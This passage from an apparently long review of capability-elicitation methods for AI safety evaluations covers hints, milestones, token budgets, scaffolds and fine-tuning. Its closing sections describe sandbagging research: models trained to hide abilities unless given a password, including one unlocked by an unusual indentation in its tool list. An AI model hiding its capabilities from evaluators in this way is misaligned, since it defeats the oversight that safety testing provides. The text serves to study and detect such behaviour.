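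The best hint level differed between the tests. On competition problems, the ranking was most accurate at a hint level of 0.7 and much less accurate when the hint was the whole solution, whereas on the exam it kept improving up to the whole solution. An evaluator who picked one level in advance could therefore choose badly, which is a good reason to spread the runs over several levels.

Van Adrichem and colleagues cite concurrent work by Yu and colleagues that applies the idea to longer tasks, ranking untuned models by starting each one partway through a successful attempt.

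### A curve for each problem

The curves above pool many problems, which can hide sharp changes on individual ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, fitted a separate curve to each problem. The central step of their training method, SEELE, is a threshold measurement, which aims to find the hint length that gives each problem a success rate of 50%. They target 50% because a model learns little from problems it always or never solves. Li and colleagues derived an upper limit on learning that is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, and this limit is highest at 50%.

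It fits a three-parameter logistic curve, the psychometric function with a threshold, slope and guess rate but no lapse rate. The level is the fraction of the solution in the prompt.

To check the formula, Li and colleagues generated 100 answers to each of 100 random problems at every hint length, and found that its curve could describe all the patterns they saw. Typically, the success rate stayed near zero until the hint included the critical steps, then rose quickly and leveled off. Problems differed in where the rise began and how steep it was, which supports fitting a separate curve to each problem.

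SEELE finds the right hint length in four rounds of eight runs. It starts with most of the solution, then fits the curve to the results so far and uses the fit to choose the next length. Success rates varied widely in the first two rounds and were close to 50% by the third and fourth. The method uses the same idea as Bayesian placement and shows that an adaptive search over hints can work with 32 runs per problem.

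However, SEELE only needs the average success rate to be near its target across thousands of training problems, which is much easier than measuring one threshold precisely. Until it has tested the extremes, it also adds two invented results to the fit, no success without a hint and certain success with the full solution. These assumptions are reasonable for training on difficult problems whose solutions include the answer. In a safety evaluation, they would exclude unaided success, which the evaluator most wants to detect, and any failures with the full solution. The hint scale is also coarse, because the solutions had at most five steps.

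### Milestones

A hazardous task may have no written solution to reveal in tenths, but evaluators can often break it into stages. The milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, starts the model at each stage as though it had already finished the earlier ones. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is the product

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(stage *n*, given stage *n* − 1).

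For the three-stage attack with a 10% chance of success at each stage, a hundred full runs would probably produce no successes. A hundred runs at each stage would produce about ten successes per stage, enough for a rough estimate of all three success rates.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics. They used tasks that the models could sometimes solve, so they could compare each estimate with the actual success rate over 100 full runs. When a run counted as a success only if the model submitted every intermediate result in the planned order, the actual rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for one task. When only the final answer mattered, the actual rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently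 too low.

The formula counts only one route to the goal, so it leaves out successes in which the model skips a milestone or takes the stages in another order. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural sequence, so the error is likely to be larger for a task like a cyberattack, where an intruder who can't guess a password may find an unpatched server instead.

The starting point for each stage also matters. Phuong and colleagues used a human's solution to the earlier stages, while Højmark and colleagues usually continued from the model's own successful attempts. A human may leave tidier files and clearer notes than the model would, in which case the conditional success rate measures how well the model does after competent human help with the earlier stages.

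### Measuring help in bits

When a model cannot get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues have an expert guide it and measure the amount of guidance in bits, a method called expert best-of-N. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer that had probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so an answer that had a one-in-eight chance carries 3 bits. Hints otherwise lack a natural unit, and bits could provide one because a bit means the same thing on every problem.

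At each step, the model proposes *N* possible actions and software sorts them from most to least probable. The expert reads down the list and picks the first that seems likely to make progress. If that action is number *i*, the method counts the choice as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits, which multiplies the estimated probability of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)).

| Position of the chosen action | Cost in bits | Effect on the estimate |
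|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | Divided by 2 |
| 2nd | 2.6 | Divided by 6 |
| 3rd | 3.6 | Divided by 12 |
| 10th | 6.8 | Divided by 110 |

The infinite series 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … sums to 1, so its terms can serve as the probabilities that the expert chooses each position. But these probabilities are the same for every step of every task, regardless of difficulty.

Suppose a task takes ten steps and the expert accepts the model's first suggestion every time. The method counts 10 bits and estimates the chance of unaided success as (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024, even though the expert corrected nothing. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time on its own, its true chance of success is 0.99^10, or about 90%, more than 900 times the estimate. If the scaffold divided the same work into twenty trivial steps, the estimate would fall below one in a million.

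Højmark and colleagues explain the error through importance sampling, a technique for studying rare events. The experimenter makes the event more common, then multiplies each result by the ratio of its natural probability to its probability under the altered conditions. When almost any action would work at a step, the expert barely changes the outcome, so the ratio should be close to 1, but expert best-of-N never multiplies by more than one half. Its estimates on the ten test tasks had little correlation with the actual success rates and were all too low, which in a safety evaluation makes a dangerous model look safer than it is.

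### Charging a model for what it did not expect

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) uses a model's own expectations to measure how much information a hint gives it. The model tries to reconstruct the main idea of a research paper it has never seen. It asks multiple-choice questions and gives a probability for each possible answer before it learns which is right. A second model, the guide, knows the paper and picks an answer. If the first model gave that answer probability *p*, the answer counts as −log₂ *p* bits, so an answer it was sure of counts as almost zero.

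In the paper's illustration, the target is a famous design for image-recognition networks. The first question is about the field of research. The model assigns computer vision a probability of 30%, so learning that this is the field provides 1.74 bits of information. After three answers totaling 7.38 bits, the model produces the right idea.

Now suppose that nobody guides the model and it picks its own answers at random, using the probabilities it gave. It would choose the same three answers with probability 2^(−7.38), or about 0.6%. It might also reach the idea by other routes, so its unaided chance of success is at least 0.6%. In general,

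P(unaided success) ≥ the average of 2^(−*K*) over guided runs,

where *K* is the total cost of a run, including a charge if the judge accepts the final idea only some of the time. For the ten-step task, a model that gave each correct step a probability of 99% would pay only 0.145 bits in total, and the bound would be 90%, which is exactly right.

The formula must average 2^(−*K*), because averaging *K* first gives a much weaker result. If *K* is 2 bits in half the guided runs and 20 bits in the other half, the average *K* of 11 bits guarantees an unaided success rate of only 0.05%, while the average of 2^(−*K*) guarantees 12.5%.

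Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 machine-learning papers from May to September 2026. To pass, an idea had to match the paper's central subject and its defining mechanism. Claude Fable 5.1 needed the smallest hint, a median of 69.9 bits, compared with 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for the open-weight model GLM 5.3. Success with a 69.9-bit hint guarantees only that the unaided success rate is at least about one in 10^21.

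That number concerns one particular idea, and a good researcher would also be very unlikely to think of one specific paper in advance, so it does not mean that the model is hopeless at research. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the number of bits a model needs as a threshold that models must reach before they can produce good ideas on their own. The number of bits also depends on how the model asks its questions. When GPT-6 Astra could submit eight candidate ideas at once instead of one, the median it needed under a looser standard fell from 63.7 to 53.1 bits, which raises the implied probability more than a thousandfold. Two separate runs of Opus 5 had similar medians, but the bits needed for individual papers were only moderately correlated between the runs.

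Needing few bits of guidance for a hazardous capability would be strong evidence of danger. A model that needs only 3.3 bits to plan an attack has at least a 10% chance of planning it alone, provided that it follows the same questioning procedure. But a developer who wants to show that a model falls below a policy threshold needs an upper limit on unaided success, which the formula doesn't set. Even if the model needed many bits, that would not be evidence of safety, because the guide may have chosen a poor route or the model may have asked unhelpful questions.

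*Re-Search* (2026), which studies idea generation through a two-player questioning game, derives another kind of limit by counting answers. It proves that *T* answers from a set of *m* options carry at most *T* × log₂ *m* bits about the hidden solution, so ten four-option answers reveal at most 20 bits. They may reveal much less, since a question can be useless. The limit covers only the answers, so it misses any information that leaks through background material the evaluator wrote using the solution.

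### Unaided success or success with help

Evaluators could use a hint threshold to predict how often a model would succeed alone, or how often it would succeed with a user who supplies what it lacks. The second prediction is often closer to the threat model, since a person who wants to misuse a model is likely to contribute something.

The evidence for the first use is indirect. Van Adrichem and colleagues showed that hinted results from small models can forecast the unaided scores of larger ones, and that they rank weak models in roughly the right order. Their study did not show that a given threshold corresponds to a given unaided success rate on a new task. The same threshold can correspond to different rates because the slopes of the curves can differ. Where practical, a few hundred unaided runs would measure the rate more directly.

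The second use depends on whether the hint resembles anything a person could provide. Nobody knows a random 60% of the words in a solution, so a masking threshold describes no real user. Truncation is somewhat more realistic, because someone might do the first part of a task and get stuck. Hints about specific obstacles are even more realistic. In AgentCyberRange's website attacks, for example, the first hint represents a user who has already found the vulnerable page.

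Milestones suit this purpose well, even though the product of their success rates underestimates unaided success. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing the first stage of a task, 2% the second and 60% the third. The product is 0.6%, but a user who can do the second stage would raise the chance of success to 50% × 60%, or 30%. An evaluator should therefore publish the success rate at each stage as well as the product, then ask which stages the people in the threat model could complete themselves.

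Even realistic hints are usually more reliable than the help a real user would give, because the evaluator's hints are correct and address the right obstacle. A novice may not know which step is missing and may confidently supply a wrong one. A threshold measured with correct hints therefore better reflects what the model could do with an expert's help than with an average amateur's.

### Trust in the source of a hint

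A hint can change a model's answer without giving it any useful information. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to four-option exam questions saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog "thinks the answer is" one of the options. The researchers chose the suggested option regardless of whether it was right. Three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, each answered 800 questions, with 200 to 500 runs per question for each type of hint.

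They measured the effect in log-odds, which is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for an option that the model picks with probability *p*. On average, a given source raised the log-odds of the suggested option by about the same amount whether the model had previously picked it 10% or 90% of the time. The professor had the largest effect, and the friend and the dog had nearly identical effects. For Qwen and Gemma, even the dog's opinion raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average, which is enough to take an option from 25% to 71%.

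Guo and colleagues then told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was. On a four-option question, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its suggestion should have no effect, and a less accurate source should make the suggested option less likely. Both models still moved toward the suggestion at 25%, and even at 0%. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds of the suggested option, but it added 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. When the source was "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the suggested option's log-odds still rose by about 0.44.

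Both models responded to the meaning of the suggestion. When the professor said that the answer was *not* a particular option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. However, the models gave far too little weight to the source's reliability.

Trust in hints can shift the whole curve, and with it the hint threshold. If success follows a logistic curve with a slope of 10, and trust adds 2 to the log-odds of success, the threshold falls by 2/10, or 0.2. Two equally capable models could then have thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 because one relies more readily on hints. A cautious model may also look less capable than it is if it treats a correct partial solution as a user's mistaken attempt and starts again from scratch.

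It is unclear how far this applies to current evaluations. Guo and colleagues studied only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, because they needed hundreds of runs per question, and larger models may judge sources better. Their hints also named an answer, whereas a partial solution leaves the model to work out the rest. Leaving the answer out of the hint prevents the model from copying it, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the model must still decide whether to build on the steps it has been given.

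Evaluators can measure trust by giving the model some partial solutions that are plausible but wrong. A model that uses hints critically will notice the mistake at least some of the time, while a credulous one will follow it to a wrong answer. Evaluators can also attribute the same correct hint to different sources. If the threshold changes when the hint is attributed to a stranger instead of an expert, trust accounts for some of the measured effect.

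Running these controls on the same problems as the main test would be best, because susceptibility varied greatly between questions. In Guo and colleagues' data, the questions on which a friend most easily swayed a model were usually those on which a dog did too, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.89. Predicting a model's response to one source from its responses to the other two on the same question cut the prediction error to between a quarter and roughly a third of the error from using only each source's average effect.

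## Experiments that vary tokens, attempts and scaffolding

In experiments that vary tokens, the level is the token budget, the number of tokens a model may read and write in one run before the software stops it. Tokens avoid several of the problems with hints because evaluators can count them, nobody has to write out a solution first, and a real attacker can buy more of them.

One run gives a result for every token budget up to its cap. If a model first submits the right answer after 3 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at any smaller budget and a success at any larger one. Averaging many runs therefore gives a success curve that never falls as the budget grows, without new runs at each level, which a test with hints would need. This method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller budget, which is reasonable only if it has no information about its budget.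 Because all the points come from the same runs, the curve also looks smoother than one from separate experiments at each budget.

### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI Security Institute (AISI), used this method to test 12 models on seven benchmarks. Six of the models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, attempted five benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and software. Results for the other two benchmarks, both on hacking, came from earlier AISI tests. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, with a cap of 100 million.

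On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task five times under each of two feedback conditions. In one condition, the software answered every submission with "Your answer has been saved." In the other, it reported whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run in both conditions. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary, so that a run could exceed the model's context window. A judge model ended any run in which three consecutive answers meant the same thing.

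| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget in tokens | Cap | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
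| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. The comparison for SWE-Bench Pro starts from 16 million tokens, but some published evaluations allow the equivalent of only 473,000. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI found that success on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. An evaluator with a small budget would therefore miss a gain of far more than 0.3 points.

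The two large gains are imprecise. Their spread across models was almost as large as the average, and with only 12 FrontierMath tasks, a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half more tasks solved.

### What a rising curve says about a low score

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as having reached a plateau if success is rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. They measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

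slope = (success at the cap − success at half the cap)/log₁₀ 2.

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a model has reached a plateau if the second half of its budget adds less than about 0.3 points.

By this definition, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. But the definition is easy to meet, because a model counts as improving if just two of its 355 runs (five at each of 71 tasks) first succeed between 25 million and 50 million tokens.

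Other results give better evidence that large budgets matter in hacking. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated attacks and found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, with no plateau. The Decoder reports that about 8 percent of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and AISI found that no model could complete it with less than 30 million tokens.

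If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve 25% of a set of tasks, and a new model solves 10% with 1 million tokens and 20% with 10 million. If success kept rising by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens, the model would reach 25% at about 32 million tokens, which an attacker might well be able to afford. The successes that a fixed cap misses also tend to be the most worrying, because it cuts off the longest tasks first.

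A flat curve is harder to interpret. Two of the five models reached a plateau on The Last Ones, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have lacked the ability to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps. The test procedure can also flatten a curve. When models received no feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, only 2% of runs ended because the model ran out of tokens. The other 98% ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and a larger token budget alone would not have changed those runs.

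Small token budgets tend to understate the capabilities of newer models the most. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether later generations solved new tasks, solved the same tasks more reliably, or solved them with fewer tokens. On all six benchmarks in this analysis, later models solved a larger number of tasks in at least two of five runs, and on five of the six they solved those tasks more consistently. Token savings were less widespread. A developer who keeps the same small token cap for each new model may therefore miss how quickly the safety buffer is shrinking.

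### Further answers and separate runs

A model can use extra tokens to submit more answers within a run, or the evaluator can divide the tokens among several independent runs. The table shows the average gain from each on the five main benchmarks. The last column compares one long run with a set of ten runs that each get a tenth of the budget. The set counts as a success if at least one of its runs succeeds.

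| Benchmark | Gain from further answers in a run | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 points | 18.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench | 14.2 points | 28.3 points |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 points | 6.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 points | 2.8 points |

Feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. It helped slightly on SWE-Bench Pro and had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks. Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it a hint, which can raise the guess rate. A model with feedback and unlimited answers could try every option on a four-option question, so it was important that McFadyen and colleagues excluded the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

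Whether feedback is realistic depends on the threat. An intruder can see whether a password works, and a programmer can run the code, but an amateur who follows a faulty laboratory protocol may never find out which step was wrong. The condition without feedback is the better guide to threats like the last one.

Even without feedback, the main analysis counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. A user who could not check the answers would not know which one to use. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the score did not change.

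Submitting more answers also gives a judge more chances to accept a wrong one. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, and its errors are independent, a model that submits 13 bad answers has a 12% chance of passing. On Humanity's Last Exam, which a model graded, reaching 90% of the gain took 12 or 13 answers. McFadyen and colleagues checked that judge errors did not explain the gains from separate runs on the two model-judged benchmarks.

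Separate runs help only when each is long enough to make progress. Ten short runs began to outperform one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The comparison may favor the short runs, because a single run often stopped early after repeating itself and left much of its token budget unused. Newer models generally gained less from being restarted, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. An attacker would pick whichever approach worked better, so an evaluator should try both.

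### Why extra budget sometimes buys little

Two other studies from 2026 found cases where larger budgets made little difference. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government institutes from several countries. Two unnamed models, E and F, attempted two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode, with caps of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. Both models had nearly stopped improving before 1 million tokens.

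Doubling Model E's token budget on Cybench barely changed its success rate of roughly 10%, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. One reason is that it often used extra tokens to repeat itself. Transcripts showed that it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured budgets in dollars. They compared 39 Cybench challenges with 31 questions from a public exercise in which analysts trace intrusions through security logs. They replayed each finished run as though it had stopped at $0.80, then compared the result with that at the full budget of $2.10.

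| Model | Gain on hacking challenges | Gain on log investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 points | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 points | 0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 points | 6.9 points |

In a separate run on the log investigations with a cap of $4.20, DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 73.9%, up from 73.0%. The difference is well within the margin of error.

These results probably differ from AISI's partly because GPT-5.5 had little room left to improve, having already solved 91.5% of the hacking challenges for under $0.80 each. Another probable reason is that models differ in how well they can use a long run. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest of their six models leveled off earliest on FrontierMath, and Model E may have been weaker than any of them.

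How much extra compute helps also depends on the type of task. In a hacking challenge, a model can try another approach when one fails. In the log investigations, however, Kassianik and colleagues found that extra money often paid for more searches after the model had already missed the crucial piece of evidence. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that compute helps most where a task lets the model search, revise and check its work.

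The joint exercise also covered a narrower range of token budgets, from 2.5 million to 5 million. At the rate McFadyen and colleagues measured on FrontierMath, that single doubling would add only about 3.5 points. Faults in the test environment may also have mattered. An automated scan of the transcripts found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode tasks. If those tasks needed a connection that the environment didn't provide, no token budget would have been enough to solve them. But the models may have tried the internet only once they were stuck.

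Refusals can keep a model's score flat across all budgets. Claude Fable 5 refused the hacking challenges in all 117 runs, so it scored zero and would have done so at any budget. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, then 87.2% in a later test after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Other things may have changed between the two tests, but the 9.4% clearly did not measure what the model could do.

Running out of tokens is weak evidence that a model needed more of them, because failed runs are usually long. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many output tokens as the median successful run by the same model with the same scaffold. Finding out whether more tokens would help requires running the model with a higher limit.

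### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

Early research on elicitation gaps examined all kinds of improvements made after training. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues expressed the benefit of these improvements as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. The AI Security Institute cites research that puts the benefit as equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR showed in 2024 that elicitation made much more difference than model version on certain agent tasks. Both results concern models that are now several generations old.

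More recent comparisons change only the scaffold, which many researchers call a harness. A fair comparison, such as the one in *MedicalHarness* (2026), holds everything else fixed, including the tasks, model version, context window and time limit.

Changing the scaffold can change a model's score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives GPT-4o scores from 23.2% to 38.8%, depending on the scaffold. The ranges for newer Claude models are narrower, at about 4 points, but that comparison mixes two model versions.

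Some of this variation comes from faulty connections between the scaffold and the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which five scaffolds for one model differed by 27.4 points. In the same study, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who had tried only the minimal adapter would have badly underestimated the model.

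Some of the difference in scores between scaffolds is due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, with one run per task. Changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's result by up to four tasks out of 15, but the noise in a single trial was about two tasks. Evaluators need to rerun the same scaffold to tell whether a high score was luck. *What Does a Harness Buy?* points out that published comparisons had not checked whether a new scaffold changes the score more than a rerun does. In its own comparison, no scaffold led consistently on a set of hard tasks.

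Scaffolds can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models agreed across scaffolds. The estimated agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, where the data were compatible with values from almost no agreement to 0.58. A scaffold often changed which tasks a model solved without raising its overall score. Evaluators who want to know whether *any* scaffold makes a hazardous task possible should therefore examine results for each task as well as the average.

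### Putting scaffolds in order

A threshold design needs levels ordered from less to more, and scaffolds have no obvious order. Counting a scaffold's features doesn't provide one, because the survey found that complexity did not predict effectiveness. A simple scaffold with well-chosen tools performed almost as well as elaborate ones. The amount of detail in a prompt is no better as a scale. In the joint exercise, instructions to reason step by step lowered Model E's success on Intercode from 67.5% to 62.0%.

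The order of scaffolds can differ between models. The question-splitting scaffold that Gringras tested made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. A scale built from such scaffolds fails the basic requirement that success rise with the level.

One solution is to add or remove parts of a single scaffold. Seah and colleagues removed the tool for running Python but left Python installed. The models often started Python from the command line instead. Success fell, but the larger effect was on token use, which rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F on Intercode. Tools and tokens can partly replace each other, so a comparison of scaffolds at one small token budget may only show which one uses fewer tokens.

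Cost in dollars is a more general scale. An evaluator can run each scaffold at several budgets and plot the best result at each. The best result can't fall as the budget rises, provided that runs may leave money unspent. This scale also suits threat models, because a criminal group's budget is easier to estimate than its choice of software. The main drawback is that prices change, so the evaluator should also record token counts.

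To measure the effect of engineering time, the evaluator would record the best success rate after one, ten and a hundred hours of work on the scaffold. The result would depend on the engineer's skill, as the success of a real attack does. It would also show whether a capability is available to anyone who downloads a standard tool or only to a team that spends months building its own.

Both scales report the best result so far, which biases it upward. Suppose an engineer builds ten scaffolds that all have a true success rate of 50% and tests each once on 100 tasks. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 58% on average. The engineer should choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure its success on another. To guard against related errors, the AI Security Institute's protocol has researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and avoid data leakage. The institute's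 researchers also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them.

### When to stop

Since somebody can always build a better scaffold or buy more tokens, evaluators need a rule for when to stop trying to improve a model's performance. The most common proposal is to match the resources of the people in the threat model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* aims for a level of improvement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out." Google DeepMind considered going further than an attacker would, but judged this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It concluded in 2025 that the right amount of elicitation "remains an open question."

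Companies differ in how clearly they commit to such a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on whether they justify their elicitation as comprehensive enough to match potential attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and Google DeepMind 50%, while five companies scored zero. The scores measure what companies have written in their frameworks, not how much elicitation they do.

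To match an attacker, evaluators have to estimate technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, all of which the AI Security Institute says vary between malicious actors. A lone amateur might have a subscription and a weekend to spend, while a government could assign a team of engineers and pay for billions of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues argue for testing both small and large budgets because attackers differ in this way, and a cost curve covers both.

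A plateau alone is a poor reason to stop an evaluation. If the curve flattens before the evaluation has matched the attacker's resources, the evaluator should stop adding tokens and try something else, such as separate runs, different tools or a scaffold that interrupts repetition. If the curve is still rising when the evaluation matches those resources, the evaluator can stop, because the evaluation has covered the resources specified in the threat model.

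The evaluator will often run out of money first. Five runs at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks could use up to 17.75 billion tokens for a single model. The evaluator can save money by continuing only a random fifth of the unsolved runs beyond 10 million tokens and counting each later success five times. This gives an unbiased but noisier estimate of the average. If even that costs too much, the evaluator should report the score as a lower bound.

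An attacker who steals a model can also keep improving its scaffold for years after the evaluation ends, and can fine-tune the model. Developers therefore need a margin for later improvements or a schedule for retesting. Microsoft commits to repeating its evaluations at least every six months for this reason. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on explaining how they account for improvements made after training.

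### What published studies leave out

Academic papers rarely describe their elicitation in enough detail for a reader to judge it. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 papers that tested language models, mostly using a language model to extract the details. Among the full texts it could check, only 21.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on. Of papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had any. About 1.2% reported every applicable setting, although the share reached 3% for papers from 2026.

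The tested models were also often outdated. On a general capability index, the median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best one available, a difference roughly 30% larger than the one separating Claude Opus 4.5 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test dates used for that figure were estimated for most papers, and the gap was only 3.5 points among papers that gave the date. Even so, about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general.

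The audit is much better evidence of poor reporting than of the size of the elicitation gap. Its figures don't show how many papers reached the wrong conclusion, because it did not repeat any experiments and an unreported setting may have been a good one. It also illustrates how weak elicitation could reduce a score on a software benchmark from 80.8% to 9.9%, but several steps in that illustration also change the model, and most of the other steps are estimates.

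McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success over a range of budgets, describe the rules of the test and compare models at equal budgets. For the model in the earlier example, an adequate report might read: "The model solved 20% of 100 tasks with 10 million tokens per run, using a standard scaffold that two engineers spent a week improving on other tasks. It made five runs per task and could submit any number of answers, with feedback. It reached the token limit in 60% of failed runs, and its success rate was still rising by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens."

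## Experiments that vary further training

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on a task before they test it. The level is then the amount of fine-tuning, counted in demonstrations (worked examples of the task), training steps or tokens. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting does not.

If a model still can't do a hazardous task after training on a thousand demonstrations, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have chosen the wrong kind of training. Odor laboratories check their panels with a known concentration of n-butanol. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model whose ability the experimenter has hidden or removed. The experimenter knows whether the ability is still there, and can therefore tell when a method has missed it.

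### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to copy the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. Most of the prompts paired with poor answers contained a wrong password, so that only the right one would unlock good answers.

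The password reveals both ends of the response curve. The score without it is the bottom and the score with it is the top, so the effect of training is

share recovered = (score after training − locked score)/(score with password − locked score).

The elicitation method must not use the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need to elicit anything.

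Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Using 512 demonstrations was little better than using 4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, restoring most of the performance took a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that a single-letter answer carries much less information than a page of code and is easier to memorize. Thresholds measured in number of demonstrations therefore can't be compared between tasks with long and short answers.

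Training on one group of problems usually unlocked the others too, even when each group had its own password.

As a kind of blank, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers, which should have taught them nothing useful. Correctness still rose slightly on two of the four main tasks, so training can disturb a lock regardless of what it teaches. The effect was too small to explain the main results.

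### Where training failed

When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many demonstrations they received. An evaluator who didn't know the password would see the scores level off and might conclude that the model had reached its limit. This is a serious problem for models that are better at a task than anyone who could demonstrate it. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this concern about Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for hazardous abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

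Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognize good answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems per round and trained on the 64 best attempts. This recovered most of the ability in programming when the locked model was already right fairly often. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that was almost always wrong. If a model is right once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 has only a 6% chance of containing a correct answer. Fine-tuning first on a few medium-quality demonstrations often helped.

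### When training adds more than the lock hid

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at the AI Security Institute. One team built five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team had to identify those two. One model, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on many tasks. Another, Oak, hid only its hacking ability, and the password that unlocked it was an unusual indentation in the list of tools the model received.

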